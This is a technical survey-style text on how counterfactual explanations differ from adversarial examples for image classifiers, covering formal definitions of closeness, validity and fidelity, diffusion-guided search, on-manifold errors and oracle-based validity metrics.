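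The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) addresses the problem with a ground-truth classifier g, which represents how a human would classify an input. g must be correct even for slightly altered images outside the normal data distribution. An adversarial example is then an input x′ within distance δ of x that has the same class as x under g, where the tested classifier is right about x and wrong about x′. The noisy face still looks like a face without glasses, so it clearly counts as an adversarial example.

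The two definitions can also disagree. Suppose one extends the textbook's two-class definition to ten digits, and someone turns a three into a genuine eight that the classifier reads as a five. If ε is large enough, this is an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition because the classifier is wrong, but not under the extended textbook definition, because the true class has changed.

#### A realistic digit read wrongly

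Suppose someone slightly narrows the gap at the top of a handwritten four. Every reader still sees a four, but the classifier labels it a nine. The new image is realistic and differs in one small stroke, so it meets both of Wachter's criteria, and neither marks it as adversarial. Browne and Swift needed an example like this against the two criteria together. Their own position does not clearly settle whether the image is adversarial, because the individual pixels have no meaning but the gap does.

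By Freiesleben's criterion, the image is an adversarial example because its true label is "four" and the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker could put it on an envelope. The definitions from Vaeth and colleagues separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples only by fidelity, so they would have to class the image as a counterfactual, because it fits the distribution of real digits.

The image can be adversarial and still explain the decision. It shows that the classifier treats a narrow gap like a closed loop, and Wachter and colleagues hold that an explanation can describe a mistaken belief. Freiesleben agrees that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap. He considers misclassified counterfactuals especially useful for finding bugs and contesting bad decisions.

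#### A digit that people cannot agree on

If the gap in the four narrows further, half of readers may see a nine. The image can still serve as a counterfactual under Wachter's criteria, because it is close to the original and realistic, and the criteria do not refer to true labels. For Freiesleben, an input has no true label if even experts disagree about its correct class. The classifier therefore cannot be wrong about this image, so the image cannot be an adversarial example.

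He does not say how much disagreement it takes. If 90% of readers see a four, the classifier's "nine" may be an error or a defensible reading, and the image is an adversarial example only if that label is an error. Such cases may be common with a classifier that has learned digits well, because its decision boundary between four and nine should run through the ambiguous shapes, and a search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses that boundary.

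#### An input with no true label

Suppose someone erases most of the four, until all readers agree that the remaining marks are not a digit. The classifier has only ten possible answers and returns "one". On Freiesleben's definition, the altered image can never be an adversarial example, however confident the classifier is, but it can be a counterfactual if no other alternative is closer to the original. The textbook's definition also rules it out as an adversarial example, because the ground-truth classifier has a third value for inputs in no relevant class, and such inputs cannot be adversarial examples.

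Whether the image can be an adversarial example depends on the list of classes. If the postal service adds an eleventh class for "not a digit", the marks now have a true label, "one" is an error, and the same image can be an adversarial example. Wachter's "possible world" criterion similarly depends on the choice of data, since broken marks like these may occur on real envelopes but not in a collection of clean digits. For Browne and Swift, the image could explain something about the classifier because the erased strokes are visible and easy to describe, but whether it does depends on the viewer.

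### Stated limits and later replies

Freiesleben lists the lack of a formal account of misclassification as a limitation of his work. His definition refers to true labels, which are expensive to obtain or unknown, and the usual search for adversarial examples does not use them. He writes that attacks in the image domain achieve misclassification more or less by accident.

Freiesleben suggests that causal models could help distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. In an adversarial example, a small change to causally irrelevant features, such as the number of pets a loan applicant has, would unjustly affect the prediction. This definition requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what, and he doubts that causal models are suited to describing individual pixels. A model of objects and their properties might suit images better, but he does not construct one.

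He also leaves open whether a better distance would stop the search from returning adversarial images, a question that remains in dispute. He is sceptical because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible distance should treat them as close. He thinks the fault lies partly with classifiers that have not learned the robust concepts people use.

Later authors have not settled on one definition. The 2023 survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* still holds that adversarial perturbations can be considered counterfactuals, and that attack methods can generate interpretable counterfactuals when the model is robust.

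In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) adopt Freiesleben's misclassification criterion and make it a requirement for recourse, or advice on what a person can change to get a better decision. They consider a bank where a model scores loan applications but human experts make the final decision. An applicant who follows advice based only on the model may get a good enough score from the model and still be refused. Leemann and colleagues therefore require counterfactuals to change both the model's prediction and the true label, with the experts as an imperfect source of true labels, whereas Freiesleben requires only the change in prediction.

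In experiments on common datasets, whether the results were adversarial often depended more on the choice of model and distance measure than on whether the algorithm came from the recourse or the attack literature. Robust and accurate models gave recourse that was less adversarial. This supports Freiesleben's claim that the algorithm does not define the result.

The stricter requirement suits an applicant who has to convince a human panel. It is less suitable for someone inspecting a classifier, because it would exclude the four with the narrowed gap. That image reveals the classifier's mistake because its true label has not changed.

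## Closeness, validity and fidelity as formal definitions

Leemann and colleagues' definition requires a person to judge the true label of each image, which isn't feasible in a search that tries thousands. Vaeth and colleagues use fidelity instead of the true label, because a generator can estimate it.

### The three conditions

Call the original image x, the changed image x′ and the target class t. The classifier gives each class j a probability, p_cl(j | x′). The function p_data is the density of real images, which is high where such images crowd together in pixel space and almost zero for static. The user chooses a distance d and two positive thresholds, δ and ε. A counterfactual explanation is then an artificial image x′ that meets three conditions:

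- Closeness: d(x′, x) ≤ δ
- Validity: p_cl(t | x′) > p_cl(j | x′) for every other class j
- Fidelity: p_data(x′) ≥ ε

A counterfactual is a changed image x′ that lies at most δ from the original, to which the classifier assigns the target class with a higher probability than any other class, and at which the density of real images is at least ε. An adversarial example is also close and valid, but the density of real images there is at most ε. Both definitions depend on the original image and the classifier, so a picture that explains one network's decision may not be a counterfactual for another.

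Validity can be a weak condition. For a yes-or-no question such as "glasses", the target class needs a probability above 50%, but among ten digits it can be the most probable class with little more than 10%. For closeness, a prior distribution centred on x can replace the hard cutoff at δ, making nearby images more probable than distant ones. A Gaussian prior corresponds to Euclidean distance, because its logarithm falls with the square of that distance. A Laplace prior corresponds to the sum of absolute changes.

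### Affirmative examples

Vaeth and colleagues introduce the affirmative example, a type of explanation that is roughly a counterfactual of the counterfactual. It lies within δ of x′ and has a density of at least ε, and the classifier assigns it to the original class. If x is a face without glasses and x′ is nearly the same face with glasses, an affirmative example is another face without glasses that resembles x′ but may differ from x.

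An affirmative example can help show which of a counterfactual's changes affected the label. Suppose the counterfactual has lighter hair as well as glasses. If the affirmative example keeps the lighter hair, loses the glasses and gets the label "no glasses", then lighter hair alone was not enough for the label "glasses". In a test on the celebrity faces, the affirmative examples were on average 0.2 from the counterfactuals and 0.6 from the originals, which suggests that they kept much of what the counterfactuals had changed. The definition does not ensure this. A generated copy of the original photograph would normally qualify too, since it is realistic, has the original class and lies within δ of x′, but the viewer would learn nothing new from it.

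### The generative explainer problem

To find a counterfactual explanation, Vaeth and colleagues turn the definition into an optimisation problem:

maximise over x′: p_cl(t | x′), subject to p_data(x′) ≥ ε and d(x′, x) ≤ δ

Nobody can compute p_data exactly, so a generator whose own distribution, p_θ, approximates it supplies the candidates. The limit on distance becomes a penalty, and the result is what Vaeth and colleagues call the generative explainer problem:

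maximise over x′ drawn from p_θ: λ · p_cl(t | x′) − d(x′, x)

The formula no longer includes the fidelity constraint, which now appears only in the phrase "drawn from p_θ". Apart from that phrase, this is Wachter's objective with the sign reversed and the target class's probability in place of the squared gap.

The weight λ now limits how far the answer can be from the original. A probability is at most 1, so an image at distance D scores at most λ − D. If the generator can reproduce the original, that copy has distance 0 and scores at least 0. An image further away than λ scores below 0, so it can't be chosen. For example, if the nearest realistic face with glasses is at distance 2, the answer will have no glasses for any λ below 2. Vaeth and colleagues' algorithm uses the logarithm of the probability, which loosens the limit when the classifier assigns the original class a probability very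 close to 1.

The formula also doesn't ensure validity when there are more than two classes. For example, two images might be the same distance from an original nine, with "seven" as the target class. The classifier gives the first image 0.45 for "seven" and 0.55 for "nine". It gives the second 0.40 for "seven" and less than 0.07 for each remaining digit. The classifier labels only the second image a seven, so only that one is valid, but the first scores better on the objective because its probability for "seven" is higher. Solving the problem doesn't guarantee validity, closeness or fidelity, so a user has to check all three after the search.

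### The eight combinations

An image can meet or fail each of the three conditions, which gives eight combinations. In the table, the original is a photograph of a bare face and the target class is "glasses". The threshold δ is large enough to allow adding a pair of frames.

| Close | Valid | High fidelity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same face wearing glasses, labelled "glasses" (a counterfactual explanation) |
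| Yes | Yes | No | The same bare face with faint noise computed from the gradient, labelled "glasses" (an adversarial example) |
| Yes | No | Yes | The same bare face in slightly softer light, labelled "no glasses" |
| No | Yes | Yes | A different person wearing glasses, labelled "glasses" |
| Yes | No | No | The same bare face with faint random noise, labelled "no glasses" |
| No | Yes | No | Static, adjusted along the gradient until the label is "glasses" |
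| No | No | Yes | A different person without glasses, labelled "no glasses" |
| No | No | No | Ordinary static, labelled "no glasses" |

No two of these conditions imply the third. A face with added noise that changes the classifier's output is close to the original and valid, but not realistic. The same face in softer light is close and realistic, but it isn't valid if the classifier's output stays the same. A photo of a stranger in glasses can be realistic and valid without being close to the original.

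Vaeth and colleagues made images much like these last two by removing one term at a time from their search. When they removed the distance term, the faces looked very different from the originals. The faces stayed close to the originals without the classifier term, but did not change enough to flip the decision.

### No smallest change

Vaeth and colleagues describe a counterfactual as a minimal change, but their formal definition sets an upper limit δ on the distance without requiring the smallest possible change. If δ is large enough, a face with glasses and a new hairstyle qualifies as fully as a face with glasses alone. The hairstyle may then seem to matter, just as an explanation that mentions both salary and gender suggests to the loan applicant that gender mattered. The distance penalty in the generative explainer problem discourages such additions when they do not help reach the target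 class, but the definition still allows them.

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, build the minimum into the definition. They adopt a formulation that André Artelt and Barbara Hammer proposed in 2020:

minimise over x′: d(x′, x), subject to f(x′) = t and q_t(x′) ≥ ε

Here f(x′) is the class the classifier assigns to x′, and q_t is the density of images within the target class. Sevellec and colleagues remark that without the density condition, the solution is an adversarial example.

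Requiring the smallest change can make a counterfactual harder to read. The original image is not a solution because the classifier puts it in another class, so the nearest solution always lies on the edge of what the conditions allow. Either the classifier only just labels it "glasses", or it is only just realistic enough. A faint pair of frames that barely crosses the decision boundary may be the correct minimum but harder to read than a solid pair a little further away. A threshold on distance permits the solid pair, which favours the looser definition.

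### No true label

None of the three conditions refers to the class a person would give the image. A realistic image therefore counts as a counterfactual even when the classifier misclassifies it, as with the four with the narrowed gap. Conversely, an unrealistic image can count as an adversarial example even when the classifier is right. Suppose someone uses a paint program to draw crude black glasses on the photograph of the bare face. Every viewer sees glasses, and the classifier outputs "glasses". The image may still have a very low density, because no camera produces flat black lines like that across a face. If so, it is an adversarial example by definition, although viewers can see exactly what changed.

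A year earlier, in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the same group (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) used misclassification to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals, as Freiesleben does. They required a counterfactual to be a realistic example of the target class and wanted it to be as close as possible to the original. To judge the true class, they used other classifiers in place of human experts, which they called a cheap and imperfect substitute. The 2024 definitions need a generator instead of these classifiers. They also make a different distinction, because a realistic image can be misclassified and an unrealistic one can be classified correctly.

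Adding the true label would also require choosing whether the classifier must label the altered image correctly or the true label itself must change. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes a handwritten six that the network had read as a zero. Its search lengthened the stroke at the top left step by step, and each step made "six" more probable. The classifier is right at the end, so the result is not an adversarial example under the misclassification criterion. But the digit was a six all along, so a definition that requires the true label to change as well, like that of Leemann and colleagues, would reject this picture along with the four with the narrowed gap.

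### One threshold for two kinds

A close and valid image is a counterfactual explanation if its density is at least ε and an adversarial example if its density is at most ε, so an image with a density of exactly ε is both. The definitions have no category for doubtful cases. For example, a convincing face whose new glasses have a small break in the bridge is an adversarial example under a strict ε. If a user lowers ε enough, it becomes a counterfactual explanation, although the image, the classifier and the viewer's understanding of both are unchanged. The definitions require only that some thresholds exist, so calling an image one or the other means little without giving the thresholds.

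Vaeth and colleagues' definition uses a single fixed ε, which also causes a problem when the original image is unusual. If an image of a person in a strange hat already has a density below ε, every version that keeps the hat may fall below it too. The image would then have adversarial examples but no counterfactual explanations, however natural the added glasses look. When they measure fidelity, Vaeth and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the changed image with its own original.

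### Guided sampling and the density condition

The generative explainer problem relies on the generator to keep candidates realistic. Vaeth and colleagues write that their diffusion model guarantees high fidelity, but they correctly acknowledge in their conclusions that the method has no mathematical guarantees.

A diffusion model adds random noise at its steps, so in principle it can produce any image, including the noisy bare face. Such images are rare but still possible when drawing from p_θ, and searching for the highest score favours exceptions. The search also uses guidance, in which gradients push the unfinished image towards the target class and towards the original at each step. The finished images therefore follow a distribution that the classifier has helped to shape, rather than p_θ itself.

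Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, describe how guidance can push an unfinished image into a region where the diffusion model saw little training data. The model's estimate of the way back is unreliable there, so errors build up from one step to the next. They propose a correction that pulls the image back at every step. To test it, they corrupted the steps with random noise and measured how far the resulting set of images was from a set of real ones. The correction reduced this distance from 193.6 to 120.9 when the noise was mild, but only from 410.1 to 361.2 when it was strong.

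How well guidance works depends on whether the diffusion network predicts the clean image or the noise in it, a choice that is independent of the classifier. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares the two, using an unfinished image that is t parts clean image and 1 − t parts noise. If the network predicts the noise, estimating the clean image requires subtracting the noise's share and dividing by t, which multiplies the network's error by (1 − t)/t. When the unfinished image is only 1% clean image, that factor is 99. Guidance uses the classifier's gradient at the estimated clean image, so errors in the estimate can make it push hard in the wrong direction.

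Lee and Lee tested this on artificial data with a known manifold, two crossing straight lines in a 512-dimensional space. They counted a sample as on the manifold if its distance from the nearest line was within the range that covers 95% of the true data points. Under strong classifier guidance, 93.3% of samples from the network that predicted clean data met this standard, compared with 21.5% for the network that predicted velocity (a mixture of data and noise) and 0.5% for the one that predicted noise. The three networks had the same architecture and training.

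Two lines are much simpler than photographs, and the test with real pictures gave a smaller difference. Lee and Lee guided large image models towards particular species of bird. At a guidance strength where a separate classifier recognised the intended species in about 26.6% of each model's images, the images from a model that predicts clean images scored 32.9 for distance from real photographs of the species, against 38.1 for a model that predicts noise. The models also differ in size and in whether they work on pixels, so the gap is harder to attribute to what they predict than in the test with the lines.

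The diffusion model that Vaeth and colleagues trained predicts noise, the option that did worst with the lines. Under this model, the faces with added glasses were on average slightly more probable than the originals, so the results do not show a collapse. This is encouraging, although the same model generated the images and estimated their probability. A user could enforce the fidelity condition more directly by estimating the density of each finished image and discarding those below ε.

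### On-manifold adversarial examples

Even a search that always met the density condition could return adversarial examples in the ordinary sense. The definitions assume that a person will find a realistic result meaningful. Other papers do too. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, requires changes that are plausible to a human viewer, then interprets this technically as lying within the data manifold. The best-known evidence against equating realistic with meaningful is several years old.

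In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tried to settle whether a classifier can be both robust and accurate, which some researchers then doubted. They assumed that images lie on a low-dimensional manifold and asked where adversarial examples fall relative to it. They ran experiments on synthetic data with a known manifold, and on handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and CelebA faces.

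Stutz and colleagues found that regular adversarial examples leave the data manifold, which supports using fidelity to distinguish counterfactual explanations from the kind of attack that Szegedy and colleagues discovered. But they still found adversarial examples when they restricted the changes to the manifold. They describe these as generalisation errors, the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on realistic images it has not seen. Training on these examples made the classifier more accurate on new images.

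An on-manifold adversarial example is close to the original image, valid and realistic, so it meets all three conditions for a counterfactual explanation. Changing ε, the probability threshold for realism, does not exclude such examples, because the adversarial image can be as probable as the original.

The evidence is firmest for synthetic data. With real photographs, researchers have to approximate the manifold, and an image on the approximation may be slightly unreal. The classifier's "mistake" may also be a defensible reading of an ambiguous picture. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used pictures from a fully known process, and the classifier had to tell whether a shape crosses itself. Because the process is differentiable, a gradient search can look for on-manifold errors by adjusting the process's settings instead of the pixels.

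On average, these errors were nearer to the true class boundary than typical pictures were, so some were hard for people too. But they were further from the boundary than the classifier's everyday mistakes, and the crossing was often more obvious. After training with random pixel noise, the on-manifold errors came to resemble everyday mistakes and, according to the paper, were almost as excusable. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the phenomenon, and more of it in some classifiers than in others.

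Recent work on counterfactual images faces the same problem. The 2025 method that repaired the misread six changes an image by changing its code in a generator, a variational autoencoder with 64 numbers per digit. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* treats this search as an attack and uses it to produce realistic explanations. The search doesn't use the true label, so the classifier and the starting point determine whether it ends in a repaired six or in a clear six that the network classifies as a zero.

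*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares a new search of this kind with four earlier ones. On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, the earlier methods changed the classifier's answer in 92% to 98% of cases, and the new method did so in 95%. Zaher and colleagues also measured whether the changed images landed among real images of the target class, as a robust network represents them. A positive score means that they did. The new method scored 0.74. The highest score among the earlier methods was 0.05, and the one that changed the answer most often scored −0.48.

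Zaher and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier results were off-manifold adversarial examples and others were on-manifold ones. The off-manifold label is puzzling because they define the manifold as everything the generator can produce, and every method compared returns outputs of the generator. They must mean that a generator's outputs can be unrealistic, and their examples include a face with distortions under the chin. The scores somewhat favour the new method because it follows distances computed from a robust network, and the measure uses a robust network's features. Even so, success rates above 90% alongside scores near or below zero are hard to reconcile with the idea that searching a generator's outputs is enough.

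Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that "possible worlds" cannot separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because on-manifold adversarial examples belong to a possible world. They disagree with Browne and Swift about distance, and argue that a distance built on robust features can lead the search to meaningful changes. Another remedy, used by Sevellec and colleagues, is to measure density within the target class. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) explains that this is needed because a dense region may belong to the original class. For example, a face without glasses is typical of faces in general but not of faces with glasses. The remedy works only if people labelled which faces have glasses. Sevellec and colleagues sort their training images by the classifier's own predictions, so a face that it mislabels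 counts as a member of the wrong class.

Vaeth and colleagues could also accept the result and say that on-manifold adversarial examples are good counterfactual explanations, since developers often want to see a realistic picture of a classifier's mistake. This reply fails when the change is invisible. Two photographs of the same scene differ by a little sensor noise, so some changes too faint to notice leave an image perfectly realistic. If such a change flips the classifier's answer, the result is close, valid and realistic, but a viewer can't see how it differs from the original. According to the text of the 2024 paper, changes should be perceptible, but the definition sets no lower limit on the distance.

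*Counterfactual Training* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by whether the change is imperceptible, explicitly departing from Freiesleben's misclassification criterion. In training, it uses as an adversarial example the most strongly changed image from a counterfactual search that still meets its condition for a small change. By this standard, an image with an invisible change is adversarial even if it is realistic, and the four with a visibly narrowed gap is a counterfactual even though the classifier gets it wrong.

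## Measuring validity

An image is valid if the explained classifier assigns it to the target class, but a person may disagree. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with two counterfactuals for a smile classifier. Both change the classifier's answer, but the mouth changes into a smile only in the "true" counterfactual, not in the "false" one. Researchers often report measurements of both kinds of change as validity, so readers need to know which classifier or person judged the images.

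### Target accuracy and target confidence

Target accuracy is the share of changed images that the explained classifier assigns to the target class. For N original images it is

TA = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′) = t]

The sum runs over the N images, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Other papers call this the flip rate or the success rate, and their formulas can differ. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes its version as the share of images that reach the target class, but its formula counts every image whose class changes. With this formula, an image of a nine that should have become a seven would count even if the classifier labelled it a four.

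Target confidence uses the classifier's probability for the target class instead of a yes or no:

TC = (1/N) · Σ p_cl(t | x′)

Vaeth and colleagues propose using this probability to measure validity. They doubt whether network outputs reflect real confidence, but consider the probability good enough for comparing several examples under one algorithm.

Even when a method often flips a classifier's answer, the classifier may have little confidence in the new one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) compares two diffusion-based methods, DiME and ACE, on a smile classifier for celebrity faces. DiME flipped the answer for 90% of the faces and ACE for 77.5%. On COUT, which scores the transition from the original image to the counterfactual on a scale from −1 to 1, DiME got −0.28 and ACE got 0.24. The paper attributes negative scores like DiME's to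 flips in which the classifier lacked confidence.

A user can also set a minimum confidence. An image with a probability of 0.51 for "glasses" is valid at the usual threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Many results fall between these thresholds because a search for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary. A stricter threshold requires a larger change, which can be clearer. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* describes a face already on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint combination of unrelated pixels could change the classification, but a decisive change to the mouth would be easier to understand.

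However, a stricter threshold does not by itself lead the search to the mouth. In the invented classifier with 3,000 faint coordinates, the closest point on the boundary was 0.36 from the original. With a logistic output, 90% confidence requires the score to fall by 4.2 instead of 2, so the closest solution is 0.75 away in the same direction. The strength of the frame drops only from 2 to 1.86, and the faint coordinates still account for 97% of the change in the score.

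High confidence in the target class is weak evidence about an image's true label. The search for a counterfactual is designed to raise that class's probability, so a high value shows mainly that the search worked. The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was also highly confident in its wrong answers.

### Oracle classifiers

Collecting human judgements of thousands of images is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an oracle classifier instead. Väth and colleagues define oracle target accuracy as

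OTA = (1/N) · Σ 1[f_o(x′) = t]

where f_o is the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues had earlier proposed the oracle score, the share of images to which the oracle and the explained classifier assign the same class. Väth and colleagues object that the score rewards agreement on any class. If both networks still label a changed cheetah "cheetah", the counterfactual has failed but the score goes up. The objection has less force against the results of Hvilshøj and colleagues, who calculated the score only for images whose class had changed.

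Oracle target accuracy is also flawed, because it counts images that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. Together, the two accuracies give only upper and lower limits on the share of images that both the explained classifier and the oracle assign to the target class. If target accuracy is 90% and oracle target accuracy is 64%, that share is between 54% and 64%.

### The study of 92,400 images

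In 2023, Väth and colleagues used these measures to test diffusion-based counterfactuals on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They took 50 photographs from each of six classes: cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito. They changed each photograph towards each of 11 target classes, including leopard, golden retriever, carbonara and volcano, which gave 3,300 images. They did this for every combination of four variants of the method and seven classifiers, producing 92,400 images.

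The variants came from switching two components on or off. The first gave the classifier an estimate of the clean image at each step instead of the noisy image. The second was a helper classifier, a robust ResNet-50, whose gradients helped steer the image. The helper was also one of the seven classifiers. The other six were AlexNet, a UNet classifier, ConvNeXt, Swin, SimCLR and an untrained AlexNet with random weights.

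The main results are for the variant with both components and include only the most closely related target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah. They are therefore based on 300 images per classifier.

| Explained classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Target accuracy | Oracle target accuracy, lowest to highest | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
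| AlexNet | 63.3% | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| UNet | not reported | 99% | 36–57% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.8% | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 87.3% | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SimCLR | 74.2% | 45% | 7–20% | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| Random network | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

Five of the six trained classifiers assigned the target class to between 84% and 99% of the images made for them. SimCLR assigned it to a smaller share, and Väth and colleagues suspect that this is because it learned its features without class labels. The oracles in the table are the other trained classifiers, except SimCLR. For each of AlexNet, UNet, ConvNeXt and Swin, most oracles assigned the target class to fewer than half of the images made for that classifier. The robust classifier was the only one for which every oracle assigned the target class to about two-thirds of the images or more.

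These figures should be compared with the oracles' accuracy on real photographs, which is also imperfect. The robust ResNet-50 classifies only 57.9% of real photographs correctly, so it might misclassify four in ten real leopards. As an oracle, it assigned the target class to 28% to 36% of the images made for AlexNet, UNet, ConvNeXt and Swin, which is a smaller shortfall against 57.9% than against 100%. But ConvNeXt classifies 87.8% of real photographs correctly and assigned the target class to only 38% of the images made for AlexNet, so weak oracles cannot explain the whole shortfall.

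#### Removing the helper

Without the robust helper, AlexNet still assigned the target class to 98% of its images, but the oracles did so for only 3% to 10%. UNet assigned the target class to 95% of its images, ConvNeXt to 83% and Swin to 71%, while no oracle did so for more than 30% of any of these models' images. SimCLR's share rose to 57%, but the oracles' share for its images fell to between 1% and 3%. Most of these images were probably adversarial examples, as Väth and colleagues conclude.

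One interpretation of low oracle accuracy is that the classifiers rely on features that do not really determine the class. That may be right, but the search also affects the result. AlexNet's highest oracle target accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points with and without the helper, although the network was the same.

The random network's gradients carry no information about leopards or carbonara, and its target accuracy was zero. Yet the oracles detected the target class in 14% to 23% of its images made with the helper, compared with at most 4% of those made without it. The recognisable features therefore came from the helper, not from the network the images were meant to explain. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class, which would remove all of the random network's images. With a trained classifier,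 however, an image can pass this check even if much of its appearance comes from the helper.

#### Clean estimates and distant targets

Giving the classifier a noisy image instead of a clean estimate reduced target accuracy from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt, from 90% to 35% for Swin, and from 45% to 0% for SimCLR. It did not change target accuracy for the robust classifier or UNet, both of which were trained with noisy images.

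Väth and colleagues also tested the ten less closely related targets for each class, including some that required turning animals into food. Target accuracy fell to 68% for the robust classifier and 55% for Swin, and the oracles detected the target class in only 45% to 54% of the robust classifier's images. Väth and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals between such distant classes are useful. Two of the paper's 66 combinations of source and target involve no change of class, because "Alp" and "burrito" are on both lists.

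#### Closeness and FID

LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images by comparing how a pre-trained network responds to patches of each. The robust classifier's images were the furthest from the originals, at 0.38, which fits the idea that a smaller change can fool a classifier without changing the true label. But the random network's images were at 0.26, and at 0.22 without the helper, so much of the measured distance seems to come from passing a photograph through the diffusion model.

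FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more alike. It was 1.87 for the robust classifier and 0.80 for ConvNeXt. Väth and colleagues conclude that the robust classifier sometimes pushes images away from the distribution of real ones. However, their FID compares the changed images with the originals, so a convincing change from cheetah to leopard could also raise it.

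### When the oracle makes the same mistake

An oracle can also accept images that it should reject. If it was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, it may have learned the same fragile features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. When a search exploits one of these features, the oracle's answer changes along with the classifier's, even though a person still sees the original class. Shared features may be one reason why many of the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues made for one network were also misclassified by other networks.

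Some of the results from Väth and colleagues fit this explanation. Without the helper, ConvNeXt assigned the target class to 28% of Swin's images and Swin to 20% of ConvNeXt's, while the other oracles did so for 1% to 11% of the same images. ConvNeXt and Swin are also the most accurate oracles, so they may simply be better at recognising the target class. But they assigned it to only 8% and 10% of AlexNet's images, which suggests that accuracy does not fully explain the difference.

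Väth and colleagues use a committee of oracles because any single one may be wrong. A committee corrects independent mistakes, but it helps little if all its members learned the same fragile feature. A robust oracle should be harder to fool with small changes, though the one in this study was the least accurate on real photographs.

#### Tests of the metrics

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed their oracle score on the assumption that tiny adversarial changes are specific to one model, but warned that an attack on the classifier might also work on the oracle. They compared Wachter's pixel search, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and a generative method of their own to see how several metrics behave. The generative method made larger but more realistic changes. It was also used to explain a different network than the other two methods were, so the experiments are better evidence about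 the metrics than about the methods.

On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to add or remove makeup. Among the images that changed the explained classifier's prediction, the oracle also predicted the new class for 90% from the generative method, 83% from the pixel search and 33% from the prototype method. Hvilshøj and colleagues consider this a success because the generative method scored highest. But the pixel search's images resemble adversarial examples, and the oracle predicted the new class for most of them too. With only two classes, the oracle's prediction must usually have changed along with the classifier's.

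The score also depends on how researchers prepare the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the three methods twice on the same handwritten digits, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once from 0 to 1, and trained new oracles for each scale. The pixel search scored 73% on the first scale and 48% on the second, while the generative method scored 93% and 92%. The three methods ranked in the same order both times, but the pixel search's lead over the prototype method shrank from about 36 percentage points to 10.

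Their second proposal, the label variation score, uses a separate oracle for each labelled attribute:

LVS = (1/N) · Σ JS(o(x), o(x′))

Here o(x) and o(x′) are the oracle's probabilities for the original and the changed image, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Adding makeup to a face may reasonably change the probability of "lipstick" but should not change that of "smiling". The generative method showed this pattern, while the prototype method had little effect on any label. The score can reveal unintended changes, but only to labelled attributes.

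Hvilshøj and colleagues also tested the label variation score on digits with random labels, where only a few coloured pixels in the top-left corner determined the class. The generative method changed those pixels but not the digit. The other two methods also altered the digit, which the score detected.

Several existing metrics gave good scores to poor images. On a simple pixel distance, a seven that still looked like a seven scored about ten times better than one changed into a readable nine. IM1 and IM2 use autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild images, to estimate how well an image fits the target class. IM2 gave a better score to an almost black image than to a legible eight, and on the celebrity faces the three methods scored almost the same on both metrics. On a version of FID, the pixel search scored better on digits and the generative method scored better on faces. Hvilshøj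 and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of realism together with an oracle-based measure.

#### Different oracles and retrained copies

More varied oracles can at least show whether a ranking of methods depends on one network. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) re-scored its images with six public evaluators that differed in architecture, training and resolution. Each had its own decision threshold, chosen on real X-rays, so that differences in calibration would not distort the flip rates. The rankings were nearly the same, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.949, where 1 means identical order. This agreement supports the ranking but does not show how many of the images would convince a radiologist.

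*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests counterfactuals on a copy of the explained classifier, trained to imitate the original from a different random start. The "non-adversarial rate" is the share of counterfactuals flipping the original's prediction that also flip the copy's. In one test, a copyright tag in the corner of celebrity photographs was correlated with smiling. DiME flipped the original's prediction for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips worked on the copy, so about 11% of all attempts flipped both. The paper's own method flipped the original's prediction for 94% of the images, and all of those flips worked on the copy.

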